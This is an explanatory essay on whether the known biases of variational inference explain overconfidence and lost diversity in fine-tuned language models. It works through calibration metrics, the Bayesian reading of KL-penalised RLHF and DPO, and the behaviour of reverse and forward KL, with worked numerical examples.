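# Do the Biases of Approximate Bayesian Inference Explain Overconfidence and Lost Diversity in Fine-Tuned Language Models?

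## What do calibration, diversity and approximate inference mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to texts. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing and then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its answers please people or pass automatic checks. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident. They are also often repetitive, which means they give much the same answer each time a user repeats a question. Variational inference, a statistical method that approximates a hard-to-compute probability distribution with a simpler one, has similar faults. The simpler distribution is often too narrow, and it may cover only one of several good answers. A common form of fine-tuning is mathematically a kind of variational inference, so the method's known biases might explain the models' faults. Whether they do depends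 partly on what "overconfident" and "repetitive" mean, since each word can refer to several measurable things.

### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it puts a probability on every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

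A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. Software samples an answer from this distribution one token at a time, and the user sees one such sample. Each stage of training changes the distribution.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss on prompts paired with good answers to train the model to answer the question.

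Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People look at two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to turn such choices into a score. The language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) then trains to earn high scores on answers that it generates itself. A reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score too far gets worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model. The policy maximises

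average reward − β × D_KL(policy || reference)

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The regularisation strength β sets the price of moving away, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a reward model. Its loss uses the answer pairs directly to raise the probability of the chosen answer against the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) returns to training on answers the model generates, but replaces the reward model with a check of whether the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests.

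Developers usually run several of these stages in a row. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, DPO starts from the SFT model and two rounds of RLVR follow, with a KL coefficient of 0.01. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar order for a later model of the same family. But Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral, whose developers removed the KL penalty. An explanation that relies on the penalty needs further argument to cover those models.

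### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of many answers, and it differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

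The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). Take ten invented answers, which a model holds at 90%, 70% or 50%:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

ECE weights each gap by the share of answers in its row: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.24. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every row, so this model is overconfident, by 24 percentage points on average. Real confidence scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort them into bins, commonly ten. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions in each bin, while other papers use bins of equal width. This choice changes the ECE somewhat.

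The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The ten answers above score 0.25, the same as a model would get by reporting 50% confidence every time.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. In an example with five right and five wrong answers, there are 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them and ties in seven, so AUROC is 19.5/25, or 0.78.

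These scores can part company, as the same ten answers show when only the confidence changes:

| Confidence in the three rows | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.78 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Lowering the confidence to match the accuracy removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but can still be badly overconfident. The bottom row shows the opposite defect. A model can bring its ECE to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, but a user then can't use its confidence to judge any particular answer. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, and it is the only one of the three metrics that places the middle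 row ahead of both others.

Developers rarely publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine reports on recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The earlier GPT-4 report did include some.

### Four measures of confidence

All three scores need a number for the model's confidence in each answer, and there are at least four ways to get one.

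Answer-token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a tiny number for long answers, so researchers often take their geometric mean instead. The measure mixes confidence in a fact with confidence in a wording. Kadavath and colleagues point to "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which compete for probability although they are the same answer. They got good calibration from large base models by offering lettered options, so that each answer was a single token.

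Measuring confidence by agreement among samples avoids the problem of wording. For example, a researcher asks the model the same question twenty times, groups the answers by meaning and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This works badly on questions with several correct answers, because the samples can fall into different groups even when all of them are correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies such questions.

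P(True) is the model's probability that its own answer is correct. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question and its full response and must choose between "true" and "false"; the confidence is the probability of the token for "true". The same paper elicits verbalised confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes when asked. Ordinary users see only the text, so verbalised confidence is the only one of the four measures they can see without extra work.

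Papers use these names somewhat differently. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the probability of the digits of the stated confidence, not of the answer, and "self-consistency" for the average stated confidence over the samples that agree.

The measures can disagree badly for the same model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared ways of reading confidence from five open instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions (20 combinations), keeping each answer and its grade fixed. Verbalised confidence had a mean ECE of 0.433, against about 0.31 for token probability. The average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 when read after the bare question to 0.732 when read after the prompt that had produced them. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20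 combinations after the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. Mean ECE was almost the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308) because it ignores the direction of the error, while AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.702.

The shift was weaker in the base versions of the five models. This makes it harder to measure how fine-tuning affects confidence, because a difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version may reflect greater sensitivity to the prompt as well as any real change in calibration.

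Other studies find smaller disagreements between measures of confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested one reasoning model on a set of school science questions and reports an ECE of 0.383 from the length-averaged likelihood of the answer, 0.576 from the summed likelihood, and 0.320 when the model judged its own answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better, so these models contain some information about likely errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured.

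### Diversity

Diversity is about how widely a model's answers spread. Its standard measure is entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and largest when all answers are equally likely. With four equally likely answers it is log 4, or 1.39 in natural units. Entropy has a direct link to the penalty in RLHF. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out the identity

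−D_KL(π || π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

where π₀ is the reference model. The KL penalty thus contains a bonus for entropy, plus a term that favours texts to which the reference model already gives high probability.

Entropy over texts counts two wordings of the same answer as two outcomes. Researchers interested in differences of meaning often merge the samples that mean the same thing and count the distinct answers that remain. A mode is a peak of the distribution, such as one particular solution method. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of many equally good modes.

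For mathematics and programming, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each independent sample solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With four samples, the first model reaches 94%, while the second stays at 50% because its extra samples repeat its earlier answers. Pass@k counts only useful variety, so a model gains nothing by spreading its samples over many wrong answers.

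Lost diversity and overconfidence tend to appear in the same sentence, but either can occur alone. Ask a model for a prime number below ten, and suppose that it answers 2, 3, 5 or 7 equally often. After some further training it always says 7. Entropy has dropped from 1.39 to zero. The model was always right before and is always right now, so if it reports full confidence its calibration is perfect both times. (Answer-token probability would even show an improvement. Each answer used to have a probability of 25% and was right 100% of the time, which by that measure is underconfidence.)

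A theoretical result about RLVR follows the same pattern. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a policy trained only for correctness, with no bonus for entropy, can reach the best possible score by putting all its probability on one correct answer. When a question has several correct answers, any mixture of them scores equally well, so the paper's claim that every optimum is collapsed in this way is too strong. A collapsed model is certain but also right, so collapse alone doesn't make it overconfident. Ma and colleagues explain overconfidence by the fact that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on the training questions carries over to similar questions that the model gets wrong.

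A model can also lose calibration without losing diversity. Suppose training teaches a model to add "I am 99% sure" to every reply and changes nothing else. Its answers stay as varied as before, but its verbalised confidence no longer tracks how likely each answer is to be correct.

Overconfidence and lost diversity occur together in one important case, when training sharpens a calibrated model's probabilities without changing which answers it favours. Suppose a model faces many questions with two candidate answers each, gives its favourite a probability of 60%, and is right 60% of the time. If training raises that probability to 95% and the favourites stay the same, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats and a calibration gap of 35 percentage points opens. Answer-token probability and agreement among samples both describe the distribution whose spread is the model's diversity, so narrowing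 that distribution changes them directly. P(True) and verbalised confidence come from the model's replies to a separate question, so they need not change with it.

### Prior, posterior and the two directions of KL

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising probabilities using evidence. Suppose an unsigned letter arrives at an address where Anna writes 80% of the letters and Ben writes the other 20%. These are the prior probabilities. The letter is in blue ink, which Anna uses for a quarter of her letters and Ben uses for all of his, so the likelihoods are 0.25 and 1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for Anna and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Ben. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.4, gives a posterior probability of 0.5 for each writer.

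With two suspects the sum takes a moment. Over all possible texts nobody can carry it out. Variational inference therefore searches a manageable set of distributions, the variational family, for the member q that lies closest to the posterior p. Closeness here means KL divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments:

reverse KL: D_KL(q||p) = Σ q log(q/p)

forward KL: D_KL(p||q) = Σ p log(p/q)

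Reverse KL takes the average under the approximation, forward KL under the distribution that q is meant to match. (Some papers swap the two names.) Let p be the even posterior for the letter, and let q lean more and more towards Anna. For q = (0.9, 0.1) the reverse KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The other entries follow in the same way:

| q(Anna), q(Ben) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
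|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1, 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

If q rules Ben out entirely, the reverse KL is 0.69 and the forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL averages under q, so a possibility to which q gives no weight drops out of the average. Forward KL still counts that possibility at its full posterior weight.

People usually choose whichever is more convenient. Reverse KL needs samples only from q, which are easy to draw, whereas forward KL needs samples from p. Pretraining provides samples from p, because the training texts come from the distribution to be matched. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that next-token training minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. Training on a reward doesn't come with ready-made samples from p.

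### The hypothesis

The suspicion that approximate inference is to blame consists of three claims: fine-tuning is variational inference, variational inference narrows distributions, and this narrowing appears as overconfidence and lost diversity.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for the opening claim in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model serves as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the likelihood. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. This posterior is also the target distribution, the one that exactly maximises the penalised reward, and training on that objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target. The KL fit, which measures the policy's distance from the target, is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, which measures its distance from the reference model.

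The claim about narrowing depends on the leniency shown in the table above. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". But in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress that this contrast holds when the variational family is too restricted to contain the target, a condition that often goes unstated. A language model is a very flexible family. If a family is flexible enough, both divergences reach their minimum at the target itself, as both columns do at (0.5, 0.5), and a perfect optimiser would show no bias in either direction.

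*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) already attributes lost diversity to a bias of approximate inference, stating that the collapse of models under RLVR "stems from reverse KL minimization's mode-seeking behavior". But its own derivation allows a different reading. It treats standard RLVR as the limit in which the entropy bonus vanishes, and in that limit the target puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. A policy that matched this target perfectly would have no diversity, whichever KL divergence it had been trained to minimise. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two problems: developers may choose a bad target, or training may fail to reach a good one. Only a failure to reach the target is an error of inference that the known biases of variational methods could explain.

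Narrowing alone is not enough to explain overconfidence. It has to occur on questions that the model gets wrong, and it has to raise the particular measure of confidence being studied. For P(True) and verbalised confidence, that requires some mechanism beyond a narrower spread of answers.

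## In what sense is fine-tuning with a KL penalty Bayesian inference?

A short and correct derivation supports the claim that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference. The policy with the highest penalised reward is the one closest, in reverse KL, to a distribution that combines the reference model and the reward as Bayes' rule combines a prior and a likelihood. It is less clear that this distribution is a posterior in the ordinary sense, which describes what someone should believe after seeing evidence. This matters for explaining overconfidence because only a posterior in that sense gives any reason to expect calibration.

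### Reward alone has a degenerate optimum

If developers drop the penalty, they train the policy only for average reward. An average can't exceed the largest of its values, so the best policy always gives the highest-reward output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, as all correct answers do in RLVR, a policy that varies among them earns the same average reward as one that always gives the same output, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

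Without the KL penalty, better exploration doesn't prevent the loss of diversity, because a policy that had tried every possible text would still settle on the best one. A perfect reward doesn't prevent it either, because the policy would still give no probability to an output that scores 0.99 if another scores 1. Korbak and colleagues list reports of lost diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

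The penalty removes the degeneracy. With it, the policy in effect earns

r(y) + β log π₀(y) − β log π(y)

for an output y, where r is the reward, π₀ the reference model and π the policy. The last term grows without limit as the output becomes rarer. However low its reward, then, an output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability at the optimum.

### The derivation

For a single prompt, the objective is

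J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Both sums are averages under the policy, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − r(y)/β }

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log{ π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

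Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

p\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace the square brackets with Z p\*(y). The policy's probabilities add up to one, so log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π || p\*)

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Training can therefore raise J only by lowering the reverse KL from the policy to p\*. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so p\*, the target distribution, is the only optimum. If the network can't represent p\*, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL to p\*. Each prompt has its own Z and target.

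Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Earlier work on language models had mentioned the formula for the optimum without deriving it, and Lambert now presents the derivation as textbook material.

### An example with three outputs

Take a prompt with three possible outputs. A and B are both good, B slightly better, and C is bad.

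| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.448 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.552 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |

At β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.6 × e^0.8 = 1.34 for A, 0.1 × e^1 = 0.27 for B and 0.3 × e^0 = 0.30 for C. They sum to Z = 1.91, and dividing by Z gives the fourth column. The reward has shifted some probability away from C but otherwise changed little. At β = 0.1, the exponents are ten times as large. C's probability falls almost to zero, and B becomes more likely than A, even though A is six times as likely as B under the reference model.

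The reference model has an entropy of 0.90 nats. The target's entropy is 0.82 nats at β = 1 and 0.69 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is almost zero, because A's probability has dropped to about one in 80 million.

The identity also shows that a policy's reward minus its KL penalty falls below the target's by exactly β times the reverse KL from that policy to the target. At β = 0.1, the target has an average reward of 0.910 and a penalty of 0.081, which leaves 0.829. A policy that always answers B has the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.230, which leaves 0.770, or 0.059 less than the target.

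Korbak and colleagues say that this view explains how penalised training keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise credit the penalty with preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. The algebra supports only the weaker claim that the target gives every output of the reference model a positive probability, which can be as small as one in 80 million. How much diversity remains depends on β, the gaps between rewards and whether training reaches the target.

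With binary rewards, every right answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β), so right answers keep their relative proportions at any β. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. A low β narrows the target to one good answer only when the rewards of good answers differ, even slightly, as they do in the table.

### What plays the prior, the evidence and the posterior

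The Bayesian reading belongs to a tradition called control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out for agents in general. Its device is an invented yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that the behaviour was "optimal". Its probability comes from the reward:

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

This is a valid probability only if rewards are never positive. If rewards have an upper limit, we can meet this condition by subtracting that limit from every reward, which multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the target unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives p\* as the reference model's distribution over outputs, conditional on the output being optimal.

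| | The unsigned letter | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Anna or Ben wrote it | Possible outputs y |
| Prior | 0.8 and 0.2 | Reference model π₀(y) |
| Observation | Blue ink | O = 1 |
| Likelihood | 0.25 and 1 | exp(r(y)/β) |
| Probability of the observation | 0.4 | Z |
| Posterior | 0.5 and 0.5 | Target p\*(y) |

Statisticians call the probability of the observation the "evidence", which gives the evidence lower bound (ELBO) its name. Variational inference maximises this bound when it can't compute the evidence itself. The bound follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

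log p(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) × [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

≥ Σ π(y) log[π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

= J(π)/β

The penalised objective is thus β times an ELBO. Dividing the earlier identity by β shows that the gap between this ELBO and the log evidence is the reverse KL from the policy to the target.

### DPO has the same target but a different fit

DPO starts from the formula for the target and solves it for the reward:

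r(y) = β log[p\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between two rewards matters, so the troublesome β log Z cancels. Putting the policy in place of p\* gives a loss for each recorded choice of a winner y_w over a loser y_l:

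−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] )

If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the data cover enough pairs, a policy that fits the choices perfectly is the same p\*. But DPO minimises an ordinary classification loss on a fixed set of comparisons, not a reverse KL. DPO is therefore a useful comparison, because a fault in the target should appear under both methods, while a fault that comes from minimising reverse KL need not appear under DPO.

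### Modelling and inference

Korbak and colleagues consider the main benefit of the Bayesian view to be that it separates modelling (choosing the target distribution) from inference (producing samples from it). For example, to rule out swear words, one can define a target that gives zero probability to every text containing one and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. One can define this target without knowing whether a network can learn it.

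One can also carry out the inference without training, by drawing outputs from the reference model and discarding some of them. Accepting each output with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the largest possible reward, gives exact samples from the target. In the example at β = 0.1, this procedure keeps about 18% of the draws, and these split between A and B in the proportions shown in the table. The procedure becomes too slow to be practical when good outputs are rare. Where it is feasible, it can show whether the target itself causes repetition. If the accepted samples are already repetitive, the target is the cause, and better inference would not help.

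Dymetman divides the inference problem into a misspecification gap, which exists when no setting of the network's weights reproduces the target, and an optimisation gap, which exists when training doesn't find the best available setting. The textbook biases of variational inference concern misspecification.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that penalised training works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises a reward. Reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise a forward KL to a target work well although they aren't reinforcement learning. Distribution matching also lets developers set goals for the distribution as a whole. For example, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues trained models towards a target in which half of the texts mention a woman. Reward maximisation alone can't be used to set such a goal, because the reward scores one text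 at a time.

The authors also acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and that it is little help in choosing settings such as β.

### A reward is not automatically evidence

Levine concedes that setting a probability equal to an exponentiated reward may seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" at first, but defends it on the grounds that it leads to a natural posterior. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) repeats the phrase as a criticism and says the choice is popular because it is mathematically convenient.

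The form of the target can't establish whether fine-tuning is Bayesian inference, because almost any distribution can be written in that form. If p gives probability only to outputs the reference model can produce, then setting r(y) = β log[p(y)/π₀(y)] makes p the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this construction to give penalised training a target chosen in advance. Such a target can still be written as prior times likelihood, even though no data have been observed.

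McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that multiplying a starting distribution by an exponentiated loss is ordinary Bayesian conditioning only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Otherwise they call the result a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing at random among actions, whose "prior" is a default rule rather than a belief. The theorem requires the update to work for every possible observation. Control as inference formally avoids this requirement because fine-tuning has only one observation, O = 1, and one can always invent a likelihood that fits a single observation, though such a likelihood carries no information about the world.

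Others think the requirement is too strict. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) argues that a loss can validly be used to update beliefs even when there is no likelihood, and that the procedure agrees with Bayes' rule when there is one. McAlinn and Takanashi accept that the update is coherent, but as a way of making choices rather than as a way of updating beliefs. Their account fits well with the collapse seen when a model is trained on reward alone. Someone who cares only about expected reward never needs to randomise, so any spread in the optimal policy must come from an added preference such as the KL penalty.

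A developer can transform the reward into a log-likelihood. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) calls an output good if a person would prefer it to a fixed comparison output, y_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an output y is good is σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)). The logarithm of this probability becomes the new reward. At β = 1, the target is then the reference model conditioned on the output being good.

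Transforming the reward matters most for the outputs with the highest rewards. Suppose one output beats the comparison output 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their odds of winning are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so the raw Bradley-Terry reward at β = 1 multiplies the second output's probability by about ten relative to the first. The transformed reward multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Treating the raw reward as a log-likelihood therefore narrows the target distribution far more than the judgements justify.

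### The free temperature

In fine-tuning, the developer chooses the temperature β. Bayes' rule has no such adjustable parameter. The likelihood determines how far a given observation should move the prior, so the natural temperature is one.

If the reward is the log-probability that an output is good, other values of β have a simple meaning. Setting β = 0.1 raises that probability to the tenth power, which is the chance that ten independent judges would all approve the output. The OLMo 2 model mentioned earlier was trained with a coefficient of 0.01 in its RLVR rounds. If its reward had been such a log-probability, this would have been equivalent to requiring approval from a hundred independent judges. Because a single reward model consulted once provides only one judgment, its mistakes would count a hundred times along with its correct judgments, and the target would be overconfident even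 if training reached it exactly.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues remark that β has no clear meaning, and Dymetman gives numbers for binary rewards. If the reference model is right with probability a, the target is right with probability

a e^(1/β) / (1 − a + a e^(1/β))

To aim for 90% right answers, a developer needs β = 0.23 when the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 when it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90% of the time, β must be infinite, which leaves the model unchanged. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate first and working out β from it. This makes β easier to interpret, but the developer is still choosing how the model should behave rather than inferring β from evidence.

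### Probabilities of outputs are not beliefs about facts

The target is a distribution over the texts the reference model would write, given that the reward favours certain writing. Bayesian statistics usually concerns unknown quantities in the world, and *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* argues that inference in reinforcement learning should likewise deal with the unknown parameters of the system the agent is learning to control. One could also infer a distribution over a language model's weights, but penalised fine-tuning produces only one set of weights.

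Exact inference can still produce an overconfident model. For example, a model might face many questions with two candidate answers, giving the preferred answer a probability of 70% and being right 70% of the time. Raters who can't check the facts score the preferred answers 0.2 higher than the alternatives because they sound more familiar. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by e², or about 7.4, so the target gives the preferred answer 95%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. A policy that matches this target exactly is therefore overconfident by about 25 percentage points, judged by answer-token probability. If the raters had known the right answers, the same calculation would have moved probability towards those answers.

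### Should a policy be a distribution at all?

Korbak and colleagues hold that a model shouldn't always give its single best answer, even if the reward is perfect. Some alignment researchers disagree, arguing that a good decision-maker has no reason to randomise and that the model should pick the output that looks best given the available information. A developer who wants ten different samples can reward the model directly for varied outputs, or for solving the problem given that its earlier attempts failed. To these researchers, staying close to a model of web text seems a roundabout way to get variety. They value the penalty for practical reasons, because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its drift, which leaves time to update the reward model.

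Whether a model should stay close to the data depends on what the model is for. If people want a predictor or a store of human knowledge, staying close is part of the goal. It also gives some protection when nobody can specify the reward well. Korbak and colleagues grant that users may want only the best translation or summary, but they argue that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

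A related objection is that the penalty may be unnecessary. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, limits how far the policy moves in each update, and with careful tuning this limit can replace the explicit penalty. The derivation doesn't cover training without the penalty, because limiting each update slows the policy's movement but leaves the degenerate distribution as the only optimum.

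Agents raise a further problem because a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person writes only part of the transcript, and its environment supplies the rest. One can treat the agent's policy as a collection of distributions, one for each situation it may face, and apply the derivation to each. Training on reward alone then makes the agent take the single best action in every situation, which may be what its developer wants.

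Levine identifies a deeper problem in environments that involve chance. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble with a 25% chance of a reward of 3 and otherwise no reward. The gamble's average reward is lower, at 0.75. With an even prior and β = 1, the safe action has weight e^1 = 2.72 and the gamble has weight 0.25 × e^3 + 0.75 × e^0 = 5.77. Exact conditioning therefore makes the agent gamble 68% of the time, because it in effect treats the gamble as more likely to succeed than it is.

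Levine addresses this problem by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and varying only the agent's choices. This restores the usual objective of average reward minus a penalty, and the agent gambles 44% of the time. The method is still variational inference, but the variational family is chosen to exclude the exact posterior, because an agent that matched it would take bad risks.

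## What errors does variational inference make, and under what conditions?

Levine left the exact posterior out of the variational family on purpose. Statisticians usually leave it out because they can compute only with simple families, and posteriors are rarely simple. Even the best member of such a family then differs from the posterior. The choice of divergence affects where it differs and whether the fit looks too confident or too cautious.

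### One Gaussian fitted to two peaks

Suppose a posterior p is an even mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves), centred at −3 and 3 and each with variance 1. The variational family contains only single Gaussians. A single Gaussian can sit on one peak or stretch over both:

| Fit | Mean | Variance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Both peaks | 0 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

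Reverse KL grows when q puts probability where p has little. The wide fit does this between the peaks, where its density at zero is 0.126, about 28 times the posterior's. The narrow fit avoids this gap but misses half of the posterior, which adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the reverse KL, the same as ruling out Ben in the letter example.

Forward KL is large when q assigns little probability to regions where p assigns a lot. For the narrow fit, log(p/q) averages 17.3 over the half of the posterior around −3. The wide fit therefore has a much lower forward KL.

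*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the general rule for peaks that don't overlap. If q must equal one of the peaks, its reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that peak's share of the probability. For a peak with a 90% share, the reverse KL is 0.11, so ignoring a minor peak adds very little. Even a fit that represents only one of a hundred equal peaks has a reverse KL of just 4.6.

These figures describe the best fit, which training may not find. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) says that the covering fit is typically a local maximum or a saddle point of reverse KL, so training would drift from it towards a peak. In the example here, the covering fit is instead a local minimum. Among Gaussians centred at zero, reverse KL is lowest at a variance of about 7.5, where it is 0.84, and a small shift of the mean in either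 direction raises it. An optimiser that starts nearby will stop there, although fitting a single peak would give a lower reverse KL.

### Minka's α-divergences

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, puts both KL divergences on one scale. For distributions that sum to one, the α-divergence is

D_α(p||q) = [1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

The α-divergence becomes reverse KL as α approaches 0 and forward KL as α approaches 1. The approximation q must be zero wherever the target p is zero if α ≤ 0, and positive wherever p is positive if α ≥ 1. Neither constraint applies when α is between 0 and 1, and the best fit tends to cover nearby peaks of p and ignore distant ones.

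Minka fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow peak and a short, wide one. The best fit changed smoothly with α, and fastest around α = 0.5. At large negative values of α, it represented only the wide peak, which was shorter but contained more probability. The usual name for this behavior, "mode-seeking", is slightly misleading because a mode is a point of high density.

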